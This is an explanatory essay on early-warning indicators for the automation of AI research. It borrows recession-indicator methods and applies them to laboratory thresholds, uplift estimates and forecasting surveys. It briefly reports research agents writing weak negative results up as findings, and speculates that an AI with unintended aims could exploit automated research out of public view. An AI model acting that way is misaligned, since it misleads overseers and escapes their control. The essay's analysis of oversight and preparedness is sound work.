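# Designing Leading Indicators for the Automation of AI Research

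## What AI research automation is and what an early warning would do

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development, from ideas and code to experiments and analysis. It ranges from a programmer accepting a few lines from a coding assistant to an AI system designing and training its own successor without human help. People in the field call the latter recursive self-improvement, and no laboratory has yet achieved it. Automation is distinct from acceleration, which is a rise in the overall pace of AI progress above its earlier trend, whatever the cause. A laboratory may accelerate without automating anything, for example by doubling its stock of chips, and automating its programming may hardly change the pace if something else is holding the work up.

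An early warning would be a measurable signal that changes before much of AI research is automated. Economists have looked for similar signals of coming recessions since the 1930s. Whether their methods can be applied to AI research depends first on what AI researchers do and how much of it they still do themselves.

### The stages of the work

There is no agreed way to divide AI research into activities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It uses a breakdown from a small interview study, which lists six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The first four make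 up the core of the research.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster if its training examples came in order of difficulty. The first stage of the research is choosing to test that idea over a dozen others. The next is designing the experiment, which means deciding which models to train, what data to use and what to compare the results with. Running it means writing the code, finding the chips, watching for crashes and fixing bugs. Then someone has to work out whether any gain was real or due to chance, and whether to pursue the idea or drop it. Large laboratories divide this work roughly between research scientists, who do most of the choosing and designing, and research engineers, who build and run the experiments. Both groups analyse the results.

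Running experiments is the most automated part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how much slack the starting code had, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the 52-fold figure alone. OpenAI appears to be at a similar stage. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) relays an employee's account that the company has largely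 automated the training of experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them.

The evidence on research design is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-based agents (models that act over many steps on their own) worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

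Agents do much worse without a rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and wrote up the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them, but a second model, tried on one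 of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

AI still does poorly on some tasks with a measurable goal. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Coming up with a new idea seems to be a different skill from optimising something that exists, even when success can be measured.

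Models are nonetheless getting better at making judgements during a project. Anthropic showed models the work leading up to 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had another model judge whether their proposed next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments where the human had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

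At the end of 2026, people and AI divide the work roughly as described in the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People set the priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing. Scribner reports that Anthropic said in September that AI leads about 26% of its research and development work and collaborates on 90%. Both figures must depend a good deal on what counts as leading.

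### Why governments and laboratories want notice

The main worry is having too little time to prepare. Faster research would bring forward abilities with dangerous uses, in hacking or biology for example, and AISI warns that it could outpace efforts to measure those abilities and to develop and test safeguards. Suppose a laboratory needs four months to test a new model and build protections for it, and a new generation arrives every eight months. If the pace doubles, testing and building protections take up the whole interval between models. If it doubles again, the next model arrives when that work is only half done.

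Toner and colleagues also worry that people would understand less of the research as AI does more of it. Researchers already struggle to follow everything that today's systems produce. With more automation, fewer outputs would be readable by people and there would be less time to read them, but competition would push companies to automate anyway. More speculatively, an AI system with aims its makers did not intend could use the research process to pursue those aims. Much of this could happen out of public view, since companies often use new models internally before releasing them. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are, but broadly agreed that they are possible and that preparation should start now.

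An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Governments could use the time to strengthen defences against AI-assisted attacks and draw up emergency plans. Several AI companies already name automated research in their safety policies as a trigger for stronger security. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It has also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it and what lifts it. Specifying the trigger requires someone to choose what to measure.

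Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about whether an AI system that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, and how much notice is enough depends on the answer. If the system first needed large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, months or years might pass between automation inside a company and large effects outside it. A government that learned of automation on the day it happened would then still have time to act, but it would not if the skills carried over at once.

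News that AI models have crossed a warning threshold could realistically arrive months late. On 5 November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which it thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The view that AI is one more tool

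Many people who know the field well expect a less dramatic change, in which AI speeds up research but people go on doing it. As Toner and colleagues describe this view, a researcher who uses AI is like a programmer who moved from machine code to a modern language, or an accountant who swapped paper for a spreadsheet.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent progress doesn't show that models are gaining the abilities beyond coding that they would need to improve themselves. Much of that progress comes from a training method that rewards models for answers a computer can check automatically, and code suits this method very well. He points to the failures that Kirgis and colleagues recorded. He also notes that sustained improvement would need variety, whereas a crowd of agents consists of copies with the same training.

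A more general argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If tasks that took a share *p* of the original time now run *s* times faster, and the rest is unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 60% of research ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the whole would go only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% would take as long as before. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company because there is so much new code. Computing power could become another, since experiments need chips no matter how quickly an agent can write them.

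Anthropic argues that the pace of AI progress could keep rising even if no model ever acquires good research judgement. It says great ideas arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models now do well. People who only set direction can also steer far more work than before.

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). So code review slowed the work but did not keep the pace from rising. However, the finding mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which is where Salvaggio would expect the gains to be.

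People accept the arithmetic of Amdahl's law but disagree about the value of *p* and whether it will change. Toner and colleagues sketch several possibilities. AI might take over an ever larger share of the work, so that a 20% boost grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold. The share might grow just as much, but with progress levelling off as each improvement becomes harder to find. Some tasks might never be automated. Or each round of automation might uncover new work that only people can do, in which case progress could be very rapid with people still central to it. These futures would look similar in their early stages, with AI doing more of the work and research going somewhat faster.

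This is the reason for the workshop's most awkward finding, that it may be difficult to detect an extreme scenario in advance or to rule one out. Sceptics and people who expect rapid progress can both fit the same evidence to their views. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could call it a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting rapid progress could blame the software around the model and predict a quick catch-up. When the share of automated tasks rises, the person expecting rapid progress sees the start of a feedback loop, while the sceptic replies that the easy tasks went first and progress is now closer to stalling. Toner and colleagues still wanted far more systematic data collection. But more data will do little to resolve the disagreement unless people agree beforehand on what event they are looking for and which measurements would count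 as a warning of it.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify statistics by when they move relative to a dated reference event, such as the start of a recession. A leading indicator moves before the event. Permits to build new houses are one example, because builders apply for them well before they hire crews and order timber. A coincident indicator, such as the number of people on company payrolls, moves with the event. A lagging indicator moves after it. For example, the average time that unemployed people have been out of work usually keeps rising for some months after a recession ends.

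Toner and colleagues use the same distinction for AI, with "trailing" in place of "lagging". They expect benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, to lead, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can hand that task over. Information about how companies use AI internally would probably trail. Hiring patterns, for example, might trail because companies could sideline their researchers before changing whom they hire if automation came quickly. Even a leading indicator may give little warning. For the hardest work, such as setting a research direction, evidence of progress might appear only shortly before full automation.

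Three more terms describe how well a warning performs. Suppose a finance ministry issues a warning whenever building permits have fallen for six months in a row, and counts the warning as correct if a recession begins within eighteen months. If it warns in March and a recession begins in November, the lead time is eight months, which might be enough for a central bank but not for a parliament that needs two years to pass a law. If eighteen months pass without a recession, the warning was a false alarm. A recession that begins without a warning is a missed event. If the ministry warned after three months of falling permits instead of six, it would probably miss fewer recessions but raise more false alarms.

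The ministry can choose sensibly between three months and six because it can consult the record of past recessions. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, lists more than thirty since 1854. For the later ones, where the statistics exist, an economist can check how many months before each recession building permits fell, and count the times they fell and no recession followed.

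AI research has never been automated before, so no such record exists. The closest thing to a first case is Anthropic, which warned in its November 2026 share filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Outsiders can see only part of that case because the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even a well-documented case would give only one lead time for each indicator, with no way to tell whether it was typical.

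## Defining the event and dating its start

Economists test recession indicators against dates set by the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. These three criteria are depth, diffusion and duration, and according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, an extreme reading on one can partly offset a weak reading on another. The slump of early 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee classed it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

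The committee consults several monthly series, including payroll employment, industrial production and personal income without government transfers, and gives them no fixed weights. It doesn't use the newspapers' rule of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, because two very small falls would satisfy it. The rule would also miss the 2001 recession, which never had two such quarters in a row. The committee has to use some judgement because the series turn at different times, which Hall, in *The business cycle dating process*, calls the basic problem of dating a cycle. Real income peaked in July 1990, the month the committee chose as the start of the 1990 recession, but other series turned at different times.

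The committee also waits to announce a recession until there is no doubt that a peak occurred and the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions. Since 1978 it has announced the start of six recessions, each four to twelve months after it began. It has never changed a date after announcing it. The announcements come too late to serve as warnings, but for someone checking whether building permits fell in time, a late, dependable date is better than a quick one that might change.

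A recession starts at a peak, when economic activity stops rising and begins to fall. Model capabilities have risen all along, so the equivalent event in AI would be a change in how fast they rise. This is harder to detect because someone must first decide what the earlier rate was. The NBER's criteria for a recession still carry over fairly well. Depth becomes how much progress has sped up, duration becomes how long the faster pace has lasted, and diffusion becomes how many kinds of ability, or how many companies, the speedup has reached.

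There are good reasons to require that the acceleration be both sustained and widespread. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Under Amdahl's law, progress looks rapid for a while and then stalls, because the parts that AI can't improve still need as many resources as before. The paper also distinguishes the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, perhaps along with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A committee that looked only at coding scores might therefore date the start of an event that had not affected most of the world.

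### Candidate events

Full automation is the most obvious event to choose. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways, one of which is that the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call R&D automatability, under which AI must be able to make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost. If the price of running a given model halved every six months, the model would meet the equal-cost condition more than a year after it met Anthropic's.

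Both definitions concern what AI could do. Because of regulation or slow adoption, a company might keep its researchers for years after AI could have replaced them, so research could become automatable long before it is automated. A larger difficulty is that full automation may come too late to be the only event that warrants a warning. METR (2026) made this criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report's argument left out substantial acceleration before research was fully automated.

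Another candidate is a stated level of labour uplift, which is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it. A tenfold uplift would be like giving every researcher ten days of working time for each calendar day. Cotra stresses that this differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and the obvious proxies overstate it. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* (2026), argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift from coding agents of something above two.

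The remaining candidates concern the pace of progress. The other way for Anthropic to meet its threshold is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at double "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without them, where extended means over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", so that continuing the trend would probably bring further acceleration.

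Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. People often measure progress in effective compute, which is the compute used for training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency rises as a given result needs less compute. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it would in two baseline years.

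Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and replaced the whole policy in February 2026. In April it clarified what doubling the rate of progress means, and in July it revised the definition again to exclude the case where growth in computing slows sharply and AI keeps progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have halved. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might simply continue. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may well be improvements, but someone testing an indicator needs to know which version of the event it was supposed to precede.

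Other laboratories have defined the event differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a critical threshold with two criteria, either of which was sufficient. One was a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI labelled a leading indicator. The other, which it labelled a lagging indicator, was a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may no longer apply. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, had one level for models that had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at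 roughly comparable cost.

The most precise definition comes from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), which describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, about a threefold acceleration. The event would occur if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The forecasters were to compare two models by imagining how much more compute the older one's developers would have needed to match the newer one with the algorithms of their own day, given about three months to adapt. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge whether two models performed equally well.

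The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI was beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. They still disagreed widely about what a threefold acceleration would do to the world. The sample was small, at eighteen people, and METR saw signs that some of them had understood the concepts differently despite this care.

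Under the pilot's definition, up to two years could pass before anyone could confirm the event. The definition also has no condition on the cause, so a huge increase in chip purchases would satisfy it without any automation. METR asked separately about AI parity with top researchers because it wanted to know whether acceleration would follow. An indicator of AI research automation seems to need a condition on the cause, like Anthropic's, even though this makes the date much easier to dispute.

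### Why the events fall at different times

These events would not happen at the same time, and Cotra's argument from November 2026 can be used to estimate the gaps between them. Cotra notes that AI can speed up researchers without speeding up the supply of chips. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, all of the extra progress must come from algorithms.

Let *w* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, measured in doublings of effective compute, and *G* the overall speed-up. The speed-up in algorithmic progress, *a*, is then

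*a* = 1 + (*G* − 1)/*w*.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three, so *w* is one half. To reach 81-fold growth while compute still tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three years' worth of ordinary improvement in one year. If algorithms instead account for two thirds of ordinary progress, *a* is 2.5. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

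The next step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster researchers with the same number of chips don't produce proportionally more. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship, a standard form in economics in which output is each input raised to a fixed power and multiplied together. If labour has the weight *k* and experiment compute stays on its old trend, the labour uplift *U* has to be

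*U* = *a*^(1/*k*).

With equal weights, *k* is one half, so the uplift is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9. The same formulas give the uplift for other thresholds. In these calculations, *w* and *k* are both one half, and each speed-up is measured against its own baseline.

| Overall pace | Corresponding event | Algorithmic pace | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Labour uplift of two | 1.4 times | 2 times |
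| 2 times | Anthropic, July 2026 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | METR pilot, 2025 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5 times | OpenAI, April 2025 | 9 times | 81 times |

So if a laboratory's researchers became twice as fast, its overall progress would speed up by only about a fifth. If labour uplift doubled every six months, progress would reach twice its original speed thirteen months after that point, and three times nine months later. An indicator might therefore have a lead time of two years or almost none, depending on which row is used to define the event.

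These figures apply when the pace first changes. Sustaining the faster pace requires a larger uplift, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra guesses that after several months of accelerated progress the necessary uplift is about tenfold, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues show how quickly this effect could build up. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each been tripling every year, which means that research inputs have had to grow as fast as efficiency. If algorithms now progress at twice the old pace, efficiency grows ninefold a year, and research input must do the same. Experiment compute still only triples, so if labour and compute have equal weights, labour has to grow 27-fold (the square root of 3 × 27 is 9). Hiring supplies a factor of three,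 so AI has to supply a factor of nine. The required uplift from AI would then double roughly every four months just to hold progress at its new pace.

Any of Cotra's assumptions could be wrong, and the weight on labour matters a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, which lowers the labour uplift needed for a threefold algorithmic speed-up from 9 to 7.4. A labour weight of 0.3 would raise it to 39. If good ideas are useless without more experiments, the Cobb-Douglas form itself is wrong, and no amount of labour uplift would be enough.

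Experiment compute may also have departed from its old trend. If it rises to three times its trend level, the uplift needed falls from 9 to 3. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have strong reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. The date on which progress doubled would be the same, but it would be harder to attribute the doubling substantially to automation, so it would be unclear whether the event had happened.

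It may also be wrong to multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a burst of new algorithms might achieve little until the company had enough chips to exploit them, and the doubling of progress would come later than the formula implies.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

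None of this settles whether faster progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems can accelerate progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This could happen without full automation. It might also fail to happen after full automation, if ideas become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve.

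Their model follows an improvement around a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

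The authors set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

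Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. The authors think taking that figure at face value is too generous, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

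The estimate relies heavily on old data and staff surveys, and the authors expect the gain per point to be rising. An average over 16 points could easily hide a recent stretch above the threshold. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore a poor reference event for now, because nobody could identify the month it began, but it may be the event governments most need to know about. Progress could also double without it, if AI gave researchers a single large boost and then stopped improving their work. Anthropic seems to require that the trend lead to more acceleration in order to exclude that case.

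### How the baseline moves the date

People who agree to define the event as a doubling of pace still have to choose a baseline. The pilot used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, and OpenAI's 2025 wording used the pace in 2024 alone. Anthropic uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period in METR's November assessment as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025.

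The date when progress doubles depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical capabilities index, scores rise by 8 points a year until the end of 2023 and by 12 points a year from then until October 2025, after which the annual pace increases by one point every month. Measured against the earlier period, progress has doubled when the pace reaches 16, in February 2026. Measured against the later period, it has doubled when the pace reaches 24, eight months later in October 2026. The date also depends on how analysts estimate the pace, because they can't observe it directly on a particular day. If they average over the past twelve months, as they might to smooth out the gaps between models, the October date moves to April 2027.

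Anthropic uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, which is cautious if the aim is to avoid declaring an event too soon. But this requires deciding when AI's contribution became significant. If the baseline period ends too late, it will include some of the acceleration it is meant to help detect, and the event will seem to come later than it did.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models to the public ones raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the speed-up could be less than a doubling or as much as a tripling. Naming a single month would imply more precision than these estimates support, so a dating committee for AI would do better to announce a range of months, using a baseline it had fixed beforehand.

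The event would also have to be defined separately from the laboratories' own decisions about safeguards. Anthropic can declare its threshold met based on a forecast, which is sensible for a company that needs time to improve its security. But if that forecast relied on a rise in some benchmark, testing the benchmark against the declaration later would make it look like a perfect predictor, even if progress never doubled.

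## Choosing candidate signals by the economists' criteria

Once a committee has dated past recessions, economists can look for statistics that turned before them. The NBER did this in the winter of 1937–38, when the American economy was contracting sharply and a public agency wanted to know which figures might give an early sign of recovery. In *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, Mitchell and Burns (1938) compared the upturns in 487 monthly and quarterly series with the dates of earlier recoveries. They kept 71 series whose timing was fairly consistent and judged 21 of these the most trustworthy.

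Mitchell and Burns's ideal indicator would cover at least fifty years and turn a fixed number of months before every recovery, preferably six. It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction meant something, and its swings would be wide enough to recognise. It would also be connected closely enough with general business to justify expecting the same behaviour in future. No series met all these criteria. Over fifteen cycles, pig iron production turned up an average of three months before recoveries, but its timing ranged from thirteen months early to one month late. Mitchell and Burns therefore thought it unsafe to judge by any one series, or even a few.

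Geoffrey Moore repeated the exercise in 1950 with 801 series, in a study reprinted as *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions* (Moore, 1961). He tested each series for conformity, which means moving reliably with or against the business cycle, and for consistent timing at the turns. A short series can easily have a good record by luck, so he calculated how likely each record was to arise by chance. A series would lead at four or more of six turns about 22% of the time by luck alone, but at 14 or more of 21 turns, the same proportion, only 2.5% of the time. Of the 801 series, 404 passed the conformity test and 225 passed both. Moore left out another 61 that covered fewer than four expansions and four contractions, because he couldn't usefully apply his methods to them.

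Mitchell and Burns had chosen the 1938 list using data only up to 1933, so Moore could also test it against later events. All 21 indicators had a peak and a trough that matched the recession of 1937 and the recovery of 1938. Most turned up a few months before the recovery, but fewer turned down before the recession began. Eight had also contracted in 1933–35, when there was no general recession. Moore's own list, in *A Tentative List of Current Indicators* (Moore, 1950), again had 21 series, of which eight were leading, eight roughly coincident and five lagging. He kept the lagging ones because they help to confirm that a turn has happened.

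### Why some series turn first

Mitchell and Burns thought the most promising basis for a forecasting index was the idea that new orders come before output. A firm that makes machine tools takes an order, buys steel and delivers some months later. If new orders stop, the factory stays busy for a while filling the ones it already has. Building permits lead for much the same reason, and so do average weekly hours, since an employer can cut overtime more easily than dismiss people. The records fitted this account fairly well. Six of the seven series on new orders that Moore accepted typically led at both peaks and troughs.

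Knowing why a series leads also helps an analyst recognise when it is misleading. Building permits rose sharply in the spring of 1929, a few months before the Depression. Mitchell and Burns traced the whole rise to New York City, where builders were hurrying to file plans before a new law restricted the height of apartment houses and hotels. Outside New York, permits had fallen considerably.

An indicator can also stop leading when the reason it led no longer holds. Railways' purchases of equipment once began rising well before each recovery, when railways were a dominant object of investment. The lead disappeared as other industries overtook them. Mitchell and Burns pointed out that a list made thirty or forty years before theirs would surely have included railway purchases and could not have included car production.

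### The scoring plan of 1967

By the 1960s the NBER wanted a more explicit way to compare indicators. In *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) reviewed 122 series and scored each out of 100 on six criteria. The table below gives the weights and points from their *Instructions for Assigning Scores to Indicators*, along with the scores for durable goods manufacturers' new orders, one of the better leading indicators.

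| Criterion | Weight | What earned points | Durable-goods orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic significance | 20% | 75 for broad coverage of the economy, 50 for narrow | 75 |
| Statistical adequacy | 20% | Direct reporting (20), coverage (20), length of record (20), figures for the whole month (10), known error (10), comparability over time (10), known revisions (5), full description of method (5) | 72 |
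| Conformity to past cycles | 20% | A match unlikely to be chance (60), few extra turns (20), no recent lapses (10), wide swings (10) | 88 |
| Timing | 20% | Consistency unlikely to be chance (60), steady length of lead (20), no recent lapses (20) | 84 |
| Promptness | 10% | Monthly figures out by the 20th of the next month (80), weekly or daily figures as well (20) | 80 |
| Smoothness | 10% | 100 if a one-month change usually reflects the cycle, and 20 fewer for each extra month needed | 60 |

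Orders have a weighted average score of 78. They rose in all nine expansions on record and fell in all nine contractions, but lost some conformity points for an extra downturn in 1951. Their median lead was eight months at peaks and two at troughs. The leads at peaks had a standard deviation of about ten months, so orders received no points for steadiness there. Even so, only four series scored 80 or more overall, and the average score was 62.

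Moore and Shiskin admitted that their weights were arbitrary and that another investigator would choose different ones. They had the most trouble grading economic significance. They considered it indispensable, because a series that measures something central to the business cycle is more likely to keep behaving as it has. But economists had no agreed theory of the cycle to grade it by. After rejecting several schemes, Moore and Shiskin graded only breadth, reasoning that total retail sales would remain informative even if department stores declined.

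They also ran their plan on a series made from random numbers, adjusted to fluctuate about as much as a real one, using four different starting dates. The series scored zero for conformity every time, and zero for timing in all but one case, when it scored 26. It scored 60 for smoothness, the same as durable-goods orders.

### Measurement without theory

The best-known attack on this way of working is *Measurement Without Theory*, in which the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1947) reviewed a later book by Burns and Mitchell that set out the NBER's methods in full. He compared their work to Kepler's discovery of regularities in the planets' orbits, which Newton later explained. He thought it an important contribution of that kind, but doubted that economics could wait for someone like Newton to supply the theory.

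Koopmans's first argument was that nobody can decide what to measure without some theory of what matters. Burns and Mitchell had picked seven series for their most detailed analysis and justified the choice in a few lines. They had noticed that manufacturers' stocks of raw materials tend to rise in expansions while stocks of finished goods tend to fall. They discussed formal rules for classifying the two patterns instead of asking what manufacturers were trying to do.

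He then argued that such regularities are poor guides to policy. A regular lead may depend on consumers' habits, firms' technology and banks' rules all at once, and will last only while all of these stay the same. Someone who hasn't traced the lead to its causes can't tell which changes would end it. Koopmans called an untraced regularity "an instrument of unknown reliability". The railway purchases are a good example of this problem.

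Koopmans's last argument was statistical. Forty-five years of monthly figures contain 540 observations but perhaps ten business cycles, so an analyst who uses only averages over cycles discards most of the information. A statistician who assumes a particular form for people's behaviour, and for the random shocks to it, can use all 540 observations. Koopmans conceded that the conclusions then hold only if the assumptions do, and that the same data often can't test those assumptions. Cotra's calculation of labour uplift has this weakness, since the answer depends heavily on the assumed weight on labour.

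Mitchell died in October 1948, and his younger colleague Rutledge Vining replied for the NBER the following year. According to Fucidji and Neris's *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*, Vining answered that the book was meant to find hypotheses, while Koopmans's methods were for testing them, and that insisting on one approach would put research in a straitjacket. He said that any competent observer starts with some theory in mind, and that he and Koopmans disagreed over what that theory should be about. Koopmans wanted to build up from the decisions of individuals, while Vining thought a whole economy might behave in ways that couldn't be derived by adding individuals together. Fucidji and Neris also consider Koopmans's first argument unfair, since Burns and Mitchell chose their variables after a study of nine theories of the cycle.

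Vining's defence seems reasonable for business cycles, where there was a long record to explore and Moore's check on the 1938 list came out fairly well. It helps much less with AI research, which has no record of past automation to explore. Koopmans is right almost by default in that case, and signals have to be chosen mostly on theory. But the theory is weaker too. Koopmans could draw on established ideas about how consumers and firms behave, whereas people who study AI research still disagree about whether more researchers would achieve much without more chips.

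### Which criteria still work

Economic significance matters even more as a criterion for AI research signals. A signal meets it if someone can name the part of the work it measures and explain why automation would be unlikely to go far without a change in that part. Moore and Shiskin's preference for breadth also makes sense here, because a broad measure is more likely to remain useful if the hardest part of research moves from writing code to checking it. By their standard, a test of programming alone is narrow, and so is a figure from one company.

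The criterion of statistical adequacy mostly still applies. It matters whether companies report a figure directly or an analyst infers it, whether the definition stays the same, and whether anyone knows the size of the error. Complete coverage should be easier to get, since a few companies do most of the frontier research. The points for the length of a series need changing, though. Moore and Shiskin gave two points for every five years of data and four more for an unbroken run of fifteen years, so a flawless series that began three years ago could earn at most 76 out of 100.

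Smoothness is harder to achieve in AI data than in most economic data, because scores jump when a company finishes a new model and then stay flat until the next one. Averaging helps but delays the signal. Moore and Shiskin examined factory hiring, which turned about four months before job placements but was more erratic and was published later. After they smoothed it with a three-month average and allowed for the later publication, its effective lead was two months. Averaging an AI measure over a year would delay it by about six months, which could easily be its entire lead.

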